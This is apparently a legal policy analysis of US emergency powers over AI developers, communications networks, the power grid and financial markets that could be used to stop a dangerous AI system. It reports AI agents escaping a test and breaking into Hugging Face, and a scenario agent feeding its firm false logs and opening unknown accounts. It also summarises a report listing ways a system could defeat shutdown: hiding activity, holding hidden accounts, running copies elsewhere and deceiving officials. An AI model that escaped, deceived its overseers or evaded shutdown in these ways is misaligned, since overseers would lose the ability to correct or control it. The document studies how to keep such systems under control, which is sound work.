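The AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing might have ruled out an order over the July break-in. The Homeland Security Secretary could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, which the agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Also, the model that did most of the damage was unreleased, so it had earned nothing towards the $500 million threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, might have met it.

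The FRONTIER Act has no such exclusion for emergency orders, and it covers internal use. The Commerce Secretary would have had to argue that agents able to break into one platform posed a material risk of a billion-dollar disaster. OpenAI would have answered that the agents had copied only four code repositories. A provisional order would probably have been lawful, if only because no court could have reviewed the Secretary's judgment for up to 45 days.

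California's proposal has the most natural trigger, since a company whose agents escape has lost control of them. But OpenAI was already doing what an order would have required.

Earlier reporting might have helped more than any order. California's panel would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. OpenAI's staff learned on 27 June that agents in the same series of tests were misbehaving. If that had counted as a critical incident, the 48-hour deadline would have required a report to the state by 29 June, nine days before the agents escaped. Under the Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived as late as 12 July, in the middle of the attack. But OpenAI's staff decided in June that the run could continue, so they might well have decided there was nothing to report.

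### Whether officials should have the power

Lieu's main argument for his bill is that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions. In August, he said that the most advanced closed models were already hacking other companies without permission (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The history of food recalls supports him on the point that a company is more likely to cooperate with a request when the government can follow it with an order.

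Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) sets out the case against such a law. Adam Thierer of R Street thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use one in time to stop an intrusion. The Hugging Face case supports this, because for most of the attack nobody knew whom to order. His objection is much weaker when a known developer refuses to withdraw a model, and the FAA needed only three days to ground an aircraft. Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's standard and stop competing to exceed it. The rules on shutdown capability could have that effect, but it's hard to see how a power to issue emergency orders would, since it sets no standard for companies to settle at.

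Withdrawing a model to protect a water system could also harm patients in hospitals that rely on that model. The Kill Switch Act handles this risk better than its title suggests. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure and consider requiring companies to move users to a backup or an earlier version. The bill would mostly not cover companies that only publish their models' weights, because they offer no hosted service, although their models are the hardest to withdraw.

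The most serious worry is that officials would misuse the power, and events in 2026 have given developers reason to fear this. Hegseth threatened Anthropic over contract terms, and Michael has called export controls a way to keep AI companies in line. But both men were relying on existing laws. Without a dedicated power, officials use whatever old statute seems to fit, and the company gets no stated standard, hearing or deadline. Developers may therefore gain more than the government from the FRONTIER Act's exclusive procedure, if Congress closes the loophole that would let a Secretary avoid it by giving a different reason.

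## Emergency powers over communications networks

If nobody will switch off a dangerous AI system, officials might try to cut its connection to the internet. The closest federal power to this is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606). Presidents have used it on radio stations and telephone lines in wartime. No President seems to have used it on the internet, and lawyers disagree about whether one could.

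### Section 706, clause by clause

The text on govinfo contains four main powers, each with its own trigger.

| Clause | Trigger | What the President may do | When the power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Priority | A war in which the United States is engaged | Make carriers, such as phone companies, put essential defense messages first | With the war |
| (b) Obstruction | The same | Use the armed forces against people who obstruct communications by force or threats | With the war |
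| (c) Radio | A proclamation of war, threat of war, "public peril or disaster or other national emergency", or a need to preserve US neutrality | Suspend or amend the rules for stations and devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, close radio stations, or put them under a government department | When the President decides |
| (d) Wire | A proclamation of "a state or threat of war involving the United States" | Suspend or amend the rules for wire facilities, close any "facility or station for wire communication", or put it under a government department | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress so resolves |

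The section requires the government to pay owners when it uses or controls their equipment, but not when it closes their stations. The President cannot change the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, in any way the FCC could not lawfully change them itself. A company that wilfully disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $5,000, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

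In most AI crises, the President's power over communications networks would depend on the different triggers for radio and wire. A President can declare a national emergency over almost anything, but that activates only the radio clause. Data centers connect to the internet mainly through fiber-optic cables, and to close those he must proclaim a war or a threat of war. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the President's powers as available in "wartime" or a "national emergency", which is true for mobile phone towers, but a national emergency alone is not enough to close cables.

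### Where the two triggers come from

Congress regulated radio first, with a 1912 law that let the President close stations in time of "war, public peril or disaster". In 1918 it also let President Wilson take over the telephone and telegraph companies, and the Post Office ran them for about a year. The takeover power then lapsed.

Congress added the wire clause in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. A report to Congress on the bill noted that the First World War power was no longer in force and described the new one as available only "during time of war or threat of war". Congress did not copy the longer list of triggers in the radio clause, which was already law. A court would therefore find it hard to read "other national emergency" into the wire clause.

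President Roosevelt used section 706 to control radio stations and give priority to military messages. President Truman revoked those orders in 1947. In 1951 the Air Force worried that Soviet bombers could find American cities by homing in on radio signals, and Congress extended the radio clause to other devices that could guide the bombers.

*Building Cyber Walls* (West, 2021) describes how Congress kept that extension narrow. The military's first draft could have covered almost anything electrical. An Air Force general assured senators that the draft wasn't meant for televisions or taxi radios, and manufacturers warned that it might cover electric razors. Congress then limited the power to close devices to those "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". West, an Army lawyer, concludes that the clause does not cover personal computers or phones. But the five-mile limit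 applies to "devices", not to radio stations. A phone tower is a radio station even if it couldn't help a bomber navigate, so the President could probably close towers in any declared emergency.

### Whether a data center is a "facility for wire communication"

The Communications Act defines wire communication as sending "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire, cable or a similar connection. The definition includes facilities and services incidental to the sending.

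Fiber-optic cables and an internet provider's routers easily fit the definition of a wire facility. A data center is harder to classify because the equipment linking it to outside networks sends messages, but most of the building stores and processes data. An AI service fits even less well, because a customer's question travels by cable but the model's work is computing. If sending results over a cable were enough, every bank with a website would be a wire facility. Government lawyers would do better to target the data center's connections than the model.

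West argues that section 706 doesn't reach the internet at all. Her historical argument draws on Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*. In 1934 Congress deliberately left the word "systems" out of the radio clause because it feared giving the President power to shut down entire telephone and radio systems. The internet is a system of that kind.

West's other main argument is that the President has no internet rules to suspend. The FCC has long distinguished between carrying a message and processing it, and Congress kept that distinction in 1996. Processing is lightly regulated, and in 2018 the FCC put internet access in that category. The FCC reversed itself in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck down the reversal in January 2025, so her premise still holds.

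That argument proves less than West claims, because the lack of rules to suspend affects only the President's power to suspend rules. The wire clause separately lets the President close a facility or put it under government control, and a cable is a wire facility whichever rules govern the service that runs over it. For cables, the text better supports the broad reading, provided that the President can truthfully proclaim a threat of war.

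The Constitution would also limit the president. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute allowed it. West thinks an internet shutdown would come close to defying Congress, which has said the internet should remain "unfettered by Federal and State regulation". She also expects judges to give great weight to free speech. These objections are weaker against narrower orders, such as one cutting off a single customer's servers, which would silence hardly anyone.

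### Whether an agent's attack is a "threat of war"

West expects most cyberattacks to fall short of a threat of war. "War" normally implies a hostile state or at least an organized armed enemy, and an AI agent that has escaped from an American firm has neither behind it.

The government could reply that the clause requires only a proclamation by the President, and that judges rarely second-guess him on war. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Texas did so, rejecting President Trump's claim that the activities of a Venezuelan gang were an "invasion" or "predatory incursion" under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The government appealed. An escaped AI agent fits the ordinary meaning of war even less than a foreign gang does.

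The wire clause would fit much better if a foreign military used AI agents against American power stations during a stand-off, but the President would have trouble confirming in time that a foreign military was responsible. A President who had taken the July break-in at Hugging Face for a foreign attack and proclaimed a threat of war would have been wrong. Such a proclamation could also alarm the government he suspected, which is a serious risk to take for the power to close a few cables.

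### The "internet kill switch" bill of 2010

Officials began to treat section 706 as an internet power in 2009, when a White House policy review listed it among the President's authorities in cyberspace. In June 2010 Philip Reitinger, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, told the Senate that section 706 and other laws already covered presidential emergency powers.

That month Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a bill, S. 3480, to give the President a more specific power. If someone was exploiting or about to exploit a weakness in the most critical infrastructure, the President could order its owners to take emergency measures. The measures would have to be the least disruptive available and would expire after 30 days unless the President extended them. Extensions beyond 120 days would need the approval of Congress.

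Critics called the bill an internet kill switch. Lieberman responded in *S. 3480, The Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act* that the President "already has that authority" under section 706, and that the bill would give him a "scalpel" in place of a "sledgehammer". *Myth v Reality* (2011), a fact sheet defending the bill, called the existing power "nearly unchecked".

These defenses left out the wire clause's requirement that the President first proclaim a state or threat of war. The bill narrowed the kinds of order a President could give, but it did not require that proclamation, so it would have given him new authority to respond to an ordinary criminal attack on the power grid. The critics were partly right, though "kill switch" was a poor description.

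The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010) interprets section 706 more cautiously than the committee's chairman did. The committee understood the section to let the President shut down a network. It was unsure whether he could order something smaller, such as blocking one kind of malicious traffic, or give orders to a company outside the communications industry, such as a power station's owner. In an AI crisis, those smaller orders would often be more useful than a shutdown.

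An early Justice Department opinion on radio advised that the President could take over the country's stations, or control them only to stop particular messages that harmed national security. The wire clause also allows "use or control", so the same reasoning could support an order to block an AI agent's traffic and leave everyone else's alone, though the President would still need a threat of war to issue it.

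The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the bill left the powers of a new federal cybersecurity center ambiguous, according to the Internet Governance Project's *"Kill switch" bill ramifications for the DNS root zone* (2010). Free Press (2011), a media advocacy group, complained of a vague definition of an emergency and weak checks on the President. Egypt's government had just cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests, which weakened the sponsors' case. The bill and its successors up to 2012 all failed.

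A later House bill, which also didn't pass, would have restricted section 706 itself. The Office of Rep. Eshoo's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act* describes a 48-hour limit on shutdowns, which congressional leaders could extend, and compensation for both providers and their customers. Section 706 still had the same clauses in April 2026, according to the U.S. Code's *War powers of President*.

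### The procedure for shutting down mobile networks

The US government has a procedure for shutting down mobile phone networks. After the London bombings of July 2005, American officials cut mobile service in tunnels leading into New York without much coordination. An advisory committee of telecoms executives then asked for a single federal process, and the Department of Homeland Security adopted Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303) in 2006. Its purposes include preventing terrorists from setting off bombs by phone (Boasberg, 2013, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*).

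Under SOP 303, a state's homeland security adviser or the Department of Homeland Security requests a shutdown. The department's National Coordinating Center for Communications checks that the request is genuine, asks whether the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the carriers. The shutdown can cover an area as small as a tunnel or as large as a city.

In August 2011 the Bay Area's transit agency, BART, cut phone service in several San Francisco stations for three hours to disrupt a protest. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* says BART "supposedly" used SOP 303, a federal procedure. BART controlled the equipment in its own stations, though, so it would not have needed to.

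The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group, asked for the text of SOP 303 in 2012 and received a heavily redacted copy. Judge Boasberg ordered the Department of Homeland Security to release more, but an appeals court reversed him in February 2015. According to the Justice Department's summary, *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015), the court found that the procedure was a law enforcement record and that the exemption for records whose release could endanger people's lives applied. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016. Secrecy makes some sense when the threat is a bomb that could be set off by phone, but it also leaves the public unable to judge when officials would cut off a city's phones, including emergency calls.

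SOP 303 would do little about an AI agent in a data center, because closing phone towers leaves the cables working. A department also cannot give itself the power to compel carriers by writing a procedure. But a single office that verifies each request before companies act would be as useful for disconnecting a server as for closing phone towers.

### Who would give the order

The President has to issue the proclamation himself. Executive Order 13618 of 2012 then delegates the radio and wire powers to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who in July 2026 was Michael Kratsios. The office advises on research and technology and does not run networks, so it would rely on the coordinating center to reach the carriers.

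The FCC would matter most for radio, where it issues the licences and knows who runs each station. Most data center operators have no FCC licence. Private companies' engineers would have to carry out the disconnection, and those companies might hesitate. The priority clause protects carriers from liability for obeying, but the radio and wire clauses contain no such protection. A carrier that cut off a hospital by mistake could expect a lawsuit, while defying the order would cost it at most $5,000.

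### Disconnecting the escaped agent

In the escaped-agent incident, the President could declare a national emergency on the first afternoon and cite section 706, but the radio clause would not cover the data center's cables. To use the wire clause, he would have to proclaim a threat of war, and no foreign power is involved.

Colgan and colleagues list compelled network disconnection as the fifth of six steps for stopping such a system, after shutdown by the data center operator and before cutting the electricity. Many private parties would have to act, including the data center operator, the internet exchanges and the companies that carry traffic between networks. Colgan and colleagues judge the legal authorities for compelling them "ill-suited, untested, or both". Section 706 is both, because Congress wrote it for wars and no court has ruled on whether it covers the internet.

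Courts offer a better route. A judge who grants the Justice Department an injunction against the intrusions could also use the All Writs Act to order the data center's internet providers to help stop them. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order under that Act requiring a phone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. The company had done nothing wrong, but its help was necessary and took little effort. Cutting one customer's connection is a similarly light burden for an internet provider.

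Speed would depend on how much the providers had to do. West describes the government's campaign against DNSChanger, a malicious program that redirected victims' web traffic. The Justice Department obtained court orders to take over the criminals' servers, but dealing with the infected computers then took many months of voluntary work with internet providers. The escaped agent would be easier to disconnect as long as it was running in one known building.

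## Emergency powers over the electricity grid

If officials could not cut every network connection to the escaped agent, they might try to cut the electricity to its building. The Federal Power Act contains two emergency powers over the grid, but Congress wrote both to keep electricity flowing. Section 202(c), which dates from 1935, lets the Energy Department order power plants to run and utilities to connect their lines or share power. Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, allows a wider range of orders, but only after the President has identified an attack on the grid or a severe solar storm.

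| | Section 202(c) | Section 215A |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | War, or an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment or fuel, or "other causes" | A "grid security emergency" |
| Who decides that the trigger exists | Secretary of Energy | The President, in writing |
| What the Secretary may order | Temporary connections, and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity | Any emergency measures the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical grid equipment |
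| Who must obey | In practice, utilities, plant owners and grid operators | The body that sets grid reliability standards, its regional branches, and any owner, operator or user of critical grid equipment |
| Duration | "Temporary"; 90 days, renewable, if the order conflicts with environmental law | 15 days, renewable if the President makes a new finding each time |
| Record of use | Dozens of orders since 2025 | Apparently none |

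The department used section 202(c) sparingly for decades. National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* counts 21 orders between 1977 and 2024, each in response to a short crisis such as a hurricane or a cold snap. In December 2000, for example, the Energy Secretary ordered power companies to sell electricity to California when the state was close to blackouts. The article also counts 61 orders in the last two years. The Act protects a company from liability for obeying an order, even if a court later sets the order aside.

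### The Campbell orders

On 23 May 2025 the US Department of Energy ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay available for 90 days. The plant was due to close a week later, and state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the closure. *The President and the Power Grid*, by the law professors Klass and Owen, describes this as the department's first use of section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act without a request from a utility, a state or a grid operator. In its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026), the department defended a later renewal by citing shortages of electricity and power plants in parts of the Midwest. The department also cited demand from data centers, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency'*.

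Klass and Owen compare the orders with federal control of energy during the world wars. President Wilson's officials also intervened heavily, but they worked through agencies and programs that Congress had authorized, and the emergency measures ended with the war. Klass and Owen argue that the Campbell orders shift decisions to the President from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the expert agency Congress chose to regulate electricity markets, and that consumers will pay heavily for the change.

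On 11 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down the first Campbell order. At the hearing, the Justice Department's lawyer had argued that the Secretary had "sole discretion" to decide how much risk of a shortage was too much, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act*. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what would stop this authority from becoming "carte blanche" for the Secretary, Utility Dive reported.

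The court started from the order of the provisions in section 202. Section 202(a) promotes voluntary cooperation between regions. Section 202(b) lets FERC require a power plant to connect and sell electricity, but only if a utility or state commission asks and after an opportunity for a hearing. Section 202(c) comes last and lacks those safeguards. The court concluded that section 202(c) must be a last resort, since the department could otherwise use it to avoid the limits in the other two provisions.

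The court read "emergency" to mean a risk to the grid's reliability that calls for an immediate response from the Energy Department specifically. The department must find that the responsible state has not acted in time and will not. The harm itself can be years away, as in the court's example of a deteriorating nuclear plant that could cause a serious outage in three years unless someone acted now. But the "mere possibility" of a shortfall was not enough when the department gave no specifics about its likelihood, timing or severity. The department had relied on a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, but the same report found that the region had adequate resources for expected peak demand.

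The ruling cancelled only the first order, which had long expired. The department issued a seventh on 13 November, and the plant's owner says staying open has cost it more than $300 million (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). The seventh order runs until 12 February 2027.

The department has also asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A coalition of states led by West Virginia supports the request (Lotshaw 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*), while Michigan and environmental groups filed their opposition in November. The panel's definition of an emergency could therefore change.

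Nearly sixteen months passed between the first order and the ruling. A company that received an unlawful grid order during an AI crisis would probably obey it, and several renewals, before a court ruled. It could ask for a temporary stay, but the Act's liability shield gives companies a reason to comply in the meantime.

A real grid failure should meet the panel's test. In the heatwave version of the fifth test incident, data centers draw more power than the region can supply, so the department could show both a sudden rise in demand and a shortage. It could also show why states need federal help, because a state cannot suspend federal pollution limits for power plants. If attackers used AI to get into the operator's control systems and caused a shortage, that would also satisfy section 202(c), which applies regardless of who caused the shortage.

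### Moving data centers onto their own generators

In January 2026, during a large winter storm, Energy Secretary Chris Wright began using section 202(c) on large electricity users, with orders that let grid operators direct data centers to switch to their own backup generators. According to Hoplamazian's *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*, the Energy Department issued six such authorizations from May into the summer. They went to PJM, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic, and the Southwest Power Pool, which runs from Montana to Louisiana.

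Neither operator had used the authority when Hoplamazian wrote. PJM came closest in early July, when demand on its system set a record and it warned data centers to be ready to switch within 15 minutes.

These orders fit the wording of section 202(c) fairly well, because the Secretary may require "generation" and backup generators produce electricity. They reduce the load on the grid while the data center's computers keep running, which helps a grid operator in a heatwave but would not stop a dangerous AI system running on those computers.

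They would also come too late for the other version of the fifth incident, in which data centers drop off the grid within seconds. That summer a group of data centers in Northern Virginia suddenly switched to backup power, which removed about 3% of electric demand and changed the grid's frequency. Hoplamazian cites a Reuters report that the voltage disturbances reached as far as Chicago. Even the quickest emergency order takes hours, so protection against this kind of failure has to come from technical standards adopted in advance.

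Regulators disagree about how far to go with those standards. In March 2026 NERC announced that it would issue its most serious type of alert about data centers. Three days later FERC dismissed a request from PJM's independent market monitor about a temporary moratorium on new data center connections. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked FERC to reconsider in its statement *FERC Must Reconsider Risks Posed by Data Centers to Power Grids*. The group also wants federal reliability standards for data centers, including rules that would force them to reduce their electricity use in an emergency.

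In June 2025, Texas enacted Senate Bill 6, which covers electricity customers that draw at least 75 megawatts, enough for a large data center. New customers of that size must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when the grid operator has to cut demand to prevent a wider collapse. When supply is running short, the operator can also direct large customers with backup generators to run them or to reduce their electricity use.

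The Texas equipment could physically disconnect a data center running a dangerous AI system. But the law is about electricity shortages, so officials could not rely on it when the state had plenty of power.

### Whether an AI agent's act is "malicious"

Section 215A defines a grid security emergency as the occurrence or imminent danger of one of four events, with significant adverse effects on the reliability of critical grid equipment. The events are a "malicious act using electronic communication" that disrupts the electronic systems the grid depends on, an electromagnetic pulse, a geomagnetic storm (a disturbance that the sun causes in the Earth's magnetic field) and a direct physical attack.

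The definition would plainly apply if attackers used AI to break into a grid operator's control systems, because people intended the harm, but not if data centers drew too much power. It is harder to say whether it would apply if an escaped AI agent interfered with the grid without anyone telling it to.

The usual meaning of "malicious" favours a narrow reading, because the word describes a state of mind. Congress also listed geomagnetic storms separately, which suggests it thought that harm not caused by a person had to be covered explicitly. When Congress defined a "cybersecurity incident" in the neighbouring section 215 in 2005, it wrote "malicious act or suspicious event". Section 215A includes only "malicious act", so a court would hesitate to extend it to unexplained behaviour.

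The government could reply that the definition refers to an "act" and never mentions a person. Engineers call software malicious because of what it does, and Congress wanted to protect the grid from electronic intrusions, which cause the same damage whether or not anyone planned them. Courts have also found malice without a wish to do harm. Under the federal arson statute, for example, a person acts maliciously by wilfully disregarding a likely danger. A firm that kept its agent running after clear warnings might meet that standard, but a firm whose monitoring showed nothing wrong would not.

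Whether an AI agent's act meets the definition may depend on how the agent got access. An agent that steals passwords to enter a utility's control systems looks much like a human hacker, and a court might accept that its act was malicious. If a utility uses an agent to balance its lines and the agent shuts some down by mistake, the act would probably fall outside the definition, for much the same reason that a faulty hospital update is hard to call a cyber incident.

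This uncertainty might not prevent the first order. The President makes the finding himself, possibly before investigators know who or what is responsible. The order expires after 15 days, before most lawsuits make much progress. Renewing it would be riskier if investigators had established by then that nobody intended the intrusion.

The agent must also endanger the grid itself. Breaking into hospitals or banks does not count, however much harm it does. An agent that had broken into a utility's computers might not qualify either if it was only sending false invoices to the billing office.

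### Cutting off a customer

Section 202(c) lets the Secretary order connections and deliveries but does not mention disconnection. The government could argue that the power over "delivery" includes deciding who receives electricity, so the Secretary could direct a utility to supply everyone except one data center. That argument has some force during a shortage. Without a shortage, the Secretary would struggle to show an emergency, because the appeals court requires a risk to the grid's reliability and a dangerous AI system usually poses no such risk.

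Federal officials have restricted the use of electricity before. In early 1945 the War Production Board banned most illuminated advertising signs to save coal. It used wartime allocation powers that the Defense Production Act (DPA) was later based on, so officials might try to use the DPA to restrict electricity use too, though there is the same doubt about whether they can use it without a shortage.

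Section 215A gives the Secretary broader authority. It allows "emergency measures" in general and applies to any "user" of critical grid equipment, which arguably includes a data center connected directly to high-voltage lines. If an agent in a known building were attacking the grid, the Secretary could order the utility to cut the building's supply, or perhaps order the data center to shut down, to protect the grid. This may be the only situation in which a federal official clearly has authority to cut electricity to stop an AI system. The department adopted procedures for these orders in 2018, but no President appears to have made the finding required to issue one.

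### The Brown University report

The difficulties are practical as well as legal. In their October 2026 report from Brown University, Colgan and colleagues set out six steps for stopping an AI system that has escaped control, in the order officials would try them:

1. The developer, or the company running the system, detects the problem. This fails if the system hides what it is doing or nobody is watching closely.
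2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system and cancels its passwords. This fails if the system holds accounts that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. This fails if copies are running on machines it doesn't control.
4. The data center operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order against it takes time.
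5. Officials compel network companies to disconnect the system. A single missed connection may be enough to keep it online.
6. Officials have the building's electricity cut off. Backup power may keep the computers running, or the agent may have access to computers abroad.

Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly step. It matters only if the earlier steps fail because the developer won't or can't act, the system has turned the developer's own tools against it, or people can't agree quickly enough that control is lost. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could deliberately cause these failures together, for example by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown.

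The scenario is moderately severe by design, since legal obstacles might quickly give way in a catastrophe. The second test incident closely follows it. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model and trains it further for commercial hacking work. The resulting agent feeds the firm false logs and opens new accounts under the firm's verified billing relationship, so no complete list of its access exists.

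If the agent were endangering the grid, Section 215A might be a partial exception to their conclusion that no official could lawfully cut the power fast enough. But even a lawful order could fail. Officials would first have to find the right building. The order would also have to cover the backup generators, because data centers kept running on backup power when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

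USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, who says that shutting down a single building or data center "could be trivially easy". This is compatible with the Brown report, because someone inside the building can switch off both the servers and the generators, while a utility can cut only the outside supply. Cutting the supply to a shared data center would also affect its other customers, possibly including a hospital or an emergency service.

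Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. This is a little unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which has rules on shutdown capability, although those rules would not help with a copy that the developer can't reach.

The report covers only US authority over sites where models run in everyday use, and leaves out international coordination and controls built into the models. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so these sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than training centers. PJM has proposed a registry of large electricity users that could help officials find the biggest sites, but it would not record what was running inside them.

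The analysis also assumes that the agent can't quickly restart elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to move to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move before officials detect it and issue an order.

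## Emergency powers over financial markets

Existing emergency powers fit the fourth test incident, the AI trading cascade, better than any of the other five. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares and corporate bonds, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. Both can act on violent price movements alone, without having to show that the disaster was natural, that anyone acted maliciously or that an AI system was involved.

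The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission know whom to contact in a crisis, because nearly all trading in US shares and futures passes through exchanges and brokers that are registered with one of the two agencies and already take its orders.

| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend trading in one security | SEC | The SEC's opinion that the public interest and investors' protection require it | 10 business days |
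| Suspend all securities trading | SEC, if the President tells it that he does not disapprove | The same | 90 calendar days |
| Emergency order changing market rules | SEC; the President can end it | A major disturbance, actual or threatened | 10 business days, or 30 calendar days with extensions |
| Direct a futures exchange to act | CFTC | Manipulation, certain government acts, or another major market disturbance | None stated |
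| Restrict banking nationwide | President and Treasury Secretary | An emergency period that the President proclaims | None stated |
| Emergency lending beyond banks | At least five Federal Reserve governors and the Treasury Secretary | "Unusual and exigent circumstances" | Set by the Federal Reserve |

### What the SEC can order

Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gives the SEC emergency powers. The text on govinfo defines an emergency as a major market disturbance involving either sudden and excessive price swings that threaten fair and orderly markets or serious disruption to the system that completes trades. A substantial threat of either also qualifies. In 2004 Congress expanded the definition to include other major disturbances that disrupt the markets or the processing of trades. An outage at a cloud provider that many brokers use could qualify even if prices hardly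 moved.

During an emergency, the SEC can suspend, change or add to the rules on anything that it or an exchange already regulates, without notice or public comment. It could cap the size of automated orders, or forbid brokers to accept them from named funds. The SEC does not seem to have issued a ban like this on brokers, but the statute's wording supports one, since handling customers' orders is the core of brokers' regulated business. A court can pause an SEC emergency order only after a hearing before a panel of judges, and only if the panel finds the order arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

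The strongest measure is closing the whole market. The SEC must first consult the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the CFTC, unless the emergency makes that impracticable. It must then notify the President and wait for his answer. The SEC does not appear to have ever used this power.

Suspending trading in a single security is much easier and doesn't require an emergency. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), however, the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. The low threshold also encourages political requests. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks?* (2026) describes a July letter in which two members of Congress asked the SEC to suspend trading in Chinese companies that the government adds to national-security lists. Someone might likewise ask the SEC to suspend trading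 in an AI developer's shares, but that would hurt the developer's investors without shutting down its model.

### Futures and banks

The CFTC gives its orders to exchanges, which then deal with the traders. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of commodity dealers and associated persons*, it can direct an exchange to do whatever is necessary to restore orderly trading, including limiting traders' positions and setting temporary margin levels, the cash that traders must put up against possible losses. In January 1980, after President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union, the CFTC suspended trading in grain futures for two days. It does not seem to have used the power since.

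In an AI cascade, the CFTC would rely on the last part of its definition, a disturbance that prevents the market from "accurately reflecting the forces of supply and demand". A trader who had profited from the fall could argue that the funds really wanted to sell, so prices did reflect supply. The CFTC would answer that prices do not "accurately" reflect supply when a false report caused the selling. It would probably win, because it needs only "reason to believe" that an emergency exists.

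The banking powers date from the Depression. President Roosevelt closed the country's banks on 6 March 1933, and three days later Congress passed a statute that still lets a President close them. Banks began to reopen on 13 March. The U.S. Code's *Emergency limitations and restrictions on business of members of Federal Reserve System* also lets the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, declare a bank holiday in one state or part of it. The emergency can come from "acts of nature or of man", so one caused by an AI failure would fit the definition.

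Emergency lending is the more likely response today. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the central bank lend to firms other than banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020) says the central bank used this power in the crisis of 2007 to 2009 for the first time since the 1930s. Congress tightened the conditions in 2010. The section, as published by the Federal Reserve, now requires lending programs to be open to a broad group of borrowers and bars loans designed to save a single company from bankruptcy. In the test incident, the Federal Reserve could lend to securities dealers generally but could not rescue just the fund whose AI had lost the most.

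The Federal Reserve can set up emergency lending within days. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, regulators closed the bank the next day, and the Federal Reserve announced an emergency lending program for other banks two days after that. In November 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that AI agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

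### Halts that need no official

The first defence against a crash is a set of automatic rules. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, the stock exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. The first two halts don't apply after 3:25 pm. A separate rule pauses trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price moves too far from its recent average. The SEC approved these rules in advance, and nobody has to make a finding when they take effect. Futures exchanges must have their own emergency rules.

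The 7% halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and the market reopened each time. But halts can make things worse. On 24 August 2015 exchanges paused individual securities nearly 1,300 times, which made it hard to price funds that held many of them. China abandoned its new market-wide halts in January 2016 after four days, because traders had rushed to sell before the next halt began. AI systems that learned to expect a halt might also rush to sell before it.

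### How officials have used the powers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq stayed closed until 17 September. The exchanges chose to close, in consultation with the SEC, so the SEC did not need its power to suspend trading for up to 90 days. It did issue its first emergency orders under section 12(k), which made it easier for companies to buy back their own shares when trading resumed. The Dow Jones index still fell about 7% on the first day of trading. The *Emergency Securities Response Act* (2001), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have let emergency orders last up to 90 calendar days in some circumstances. Congress set the limit at 30 calendar days in 2004.

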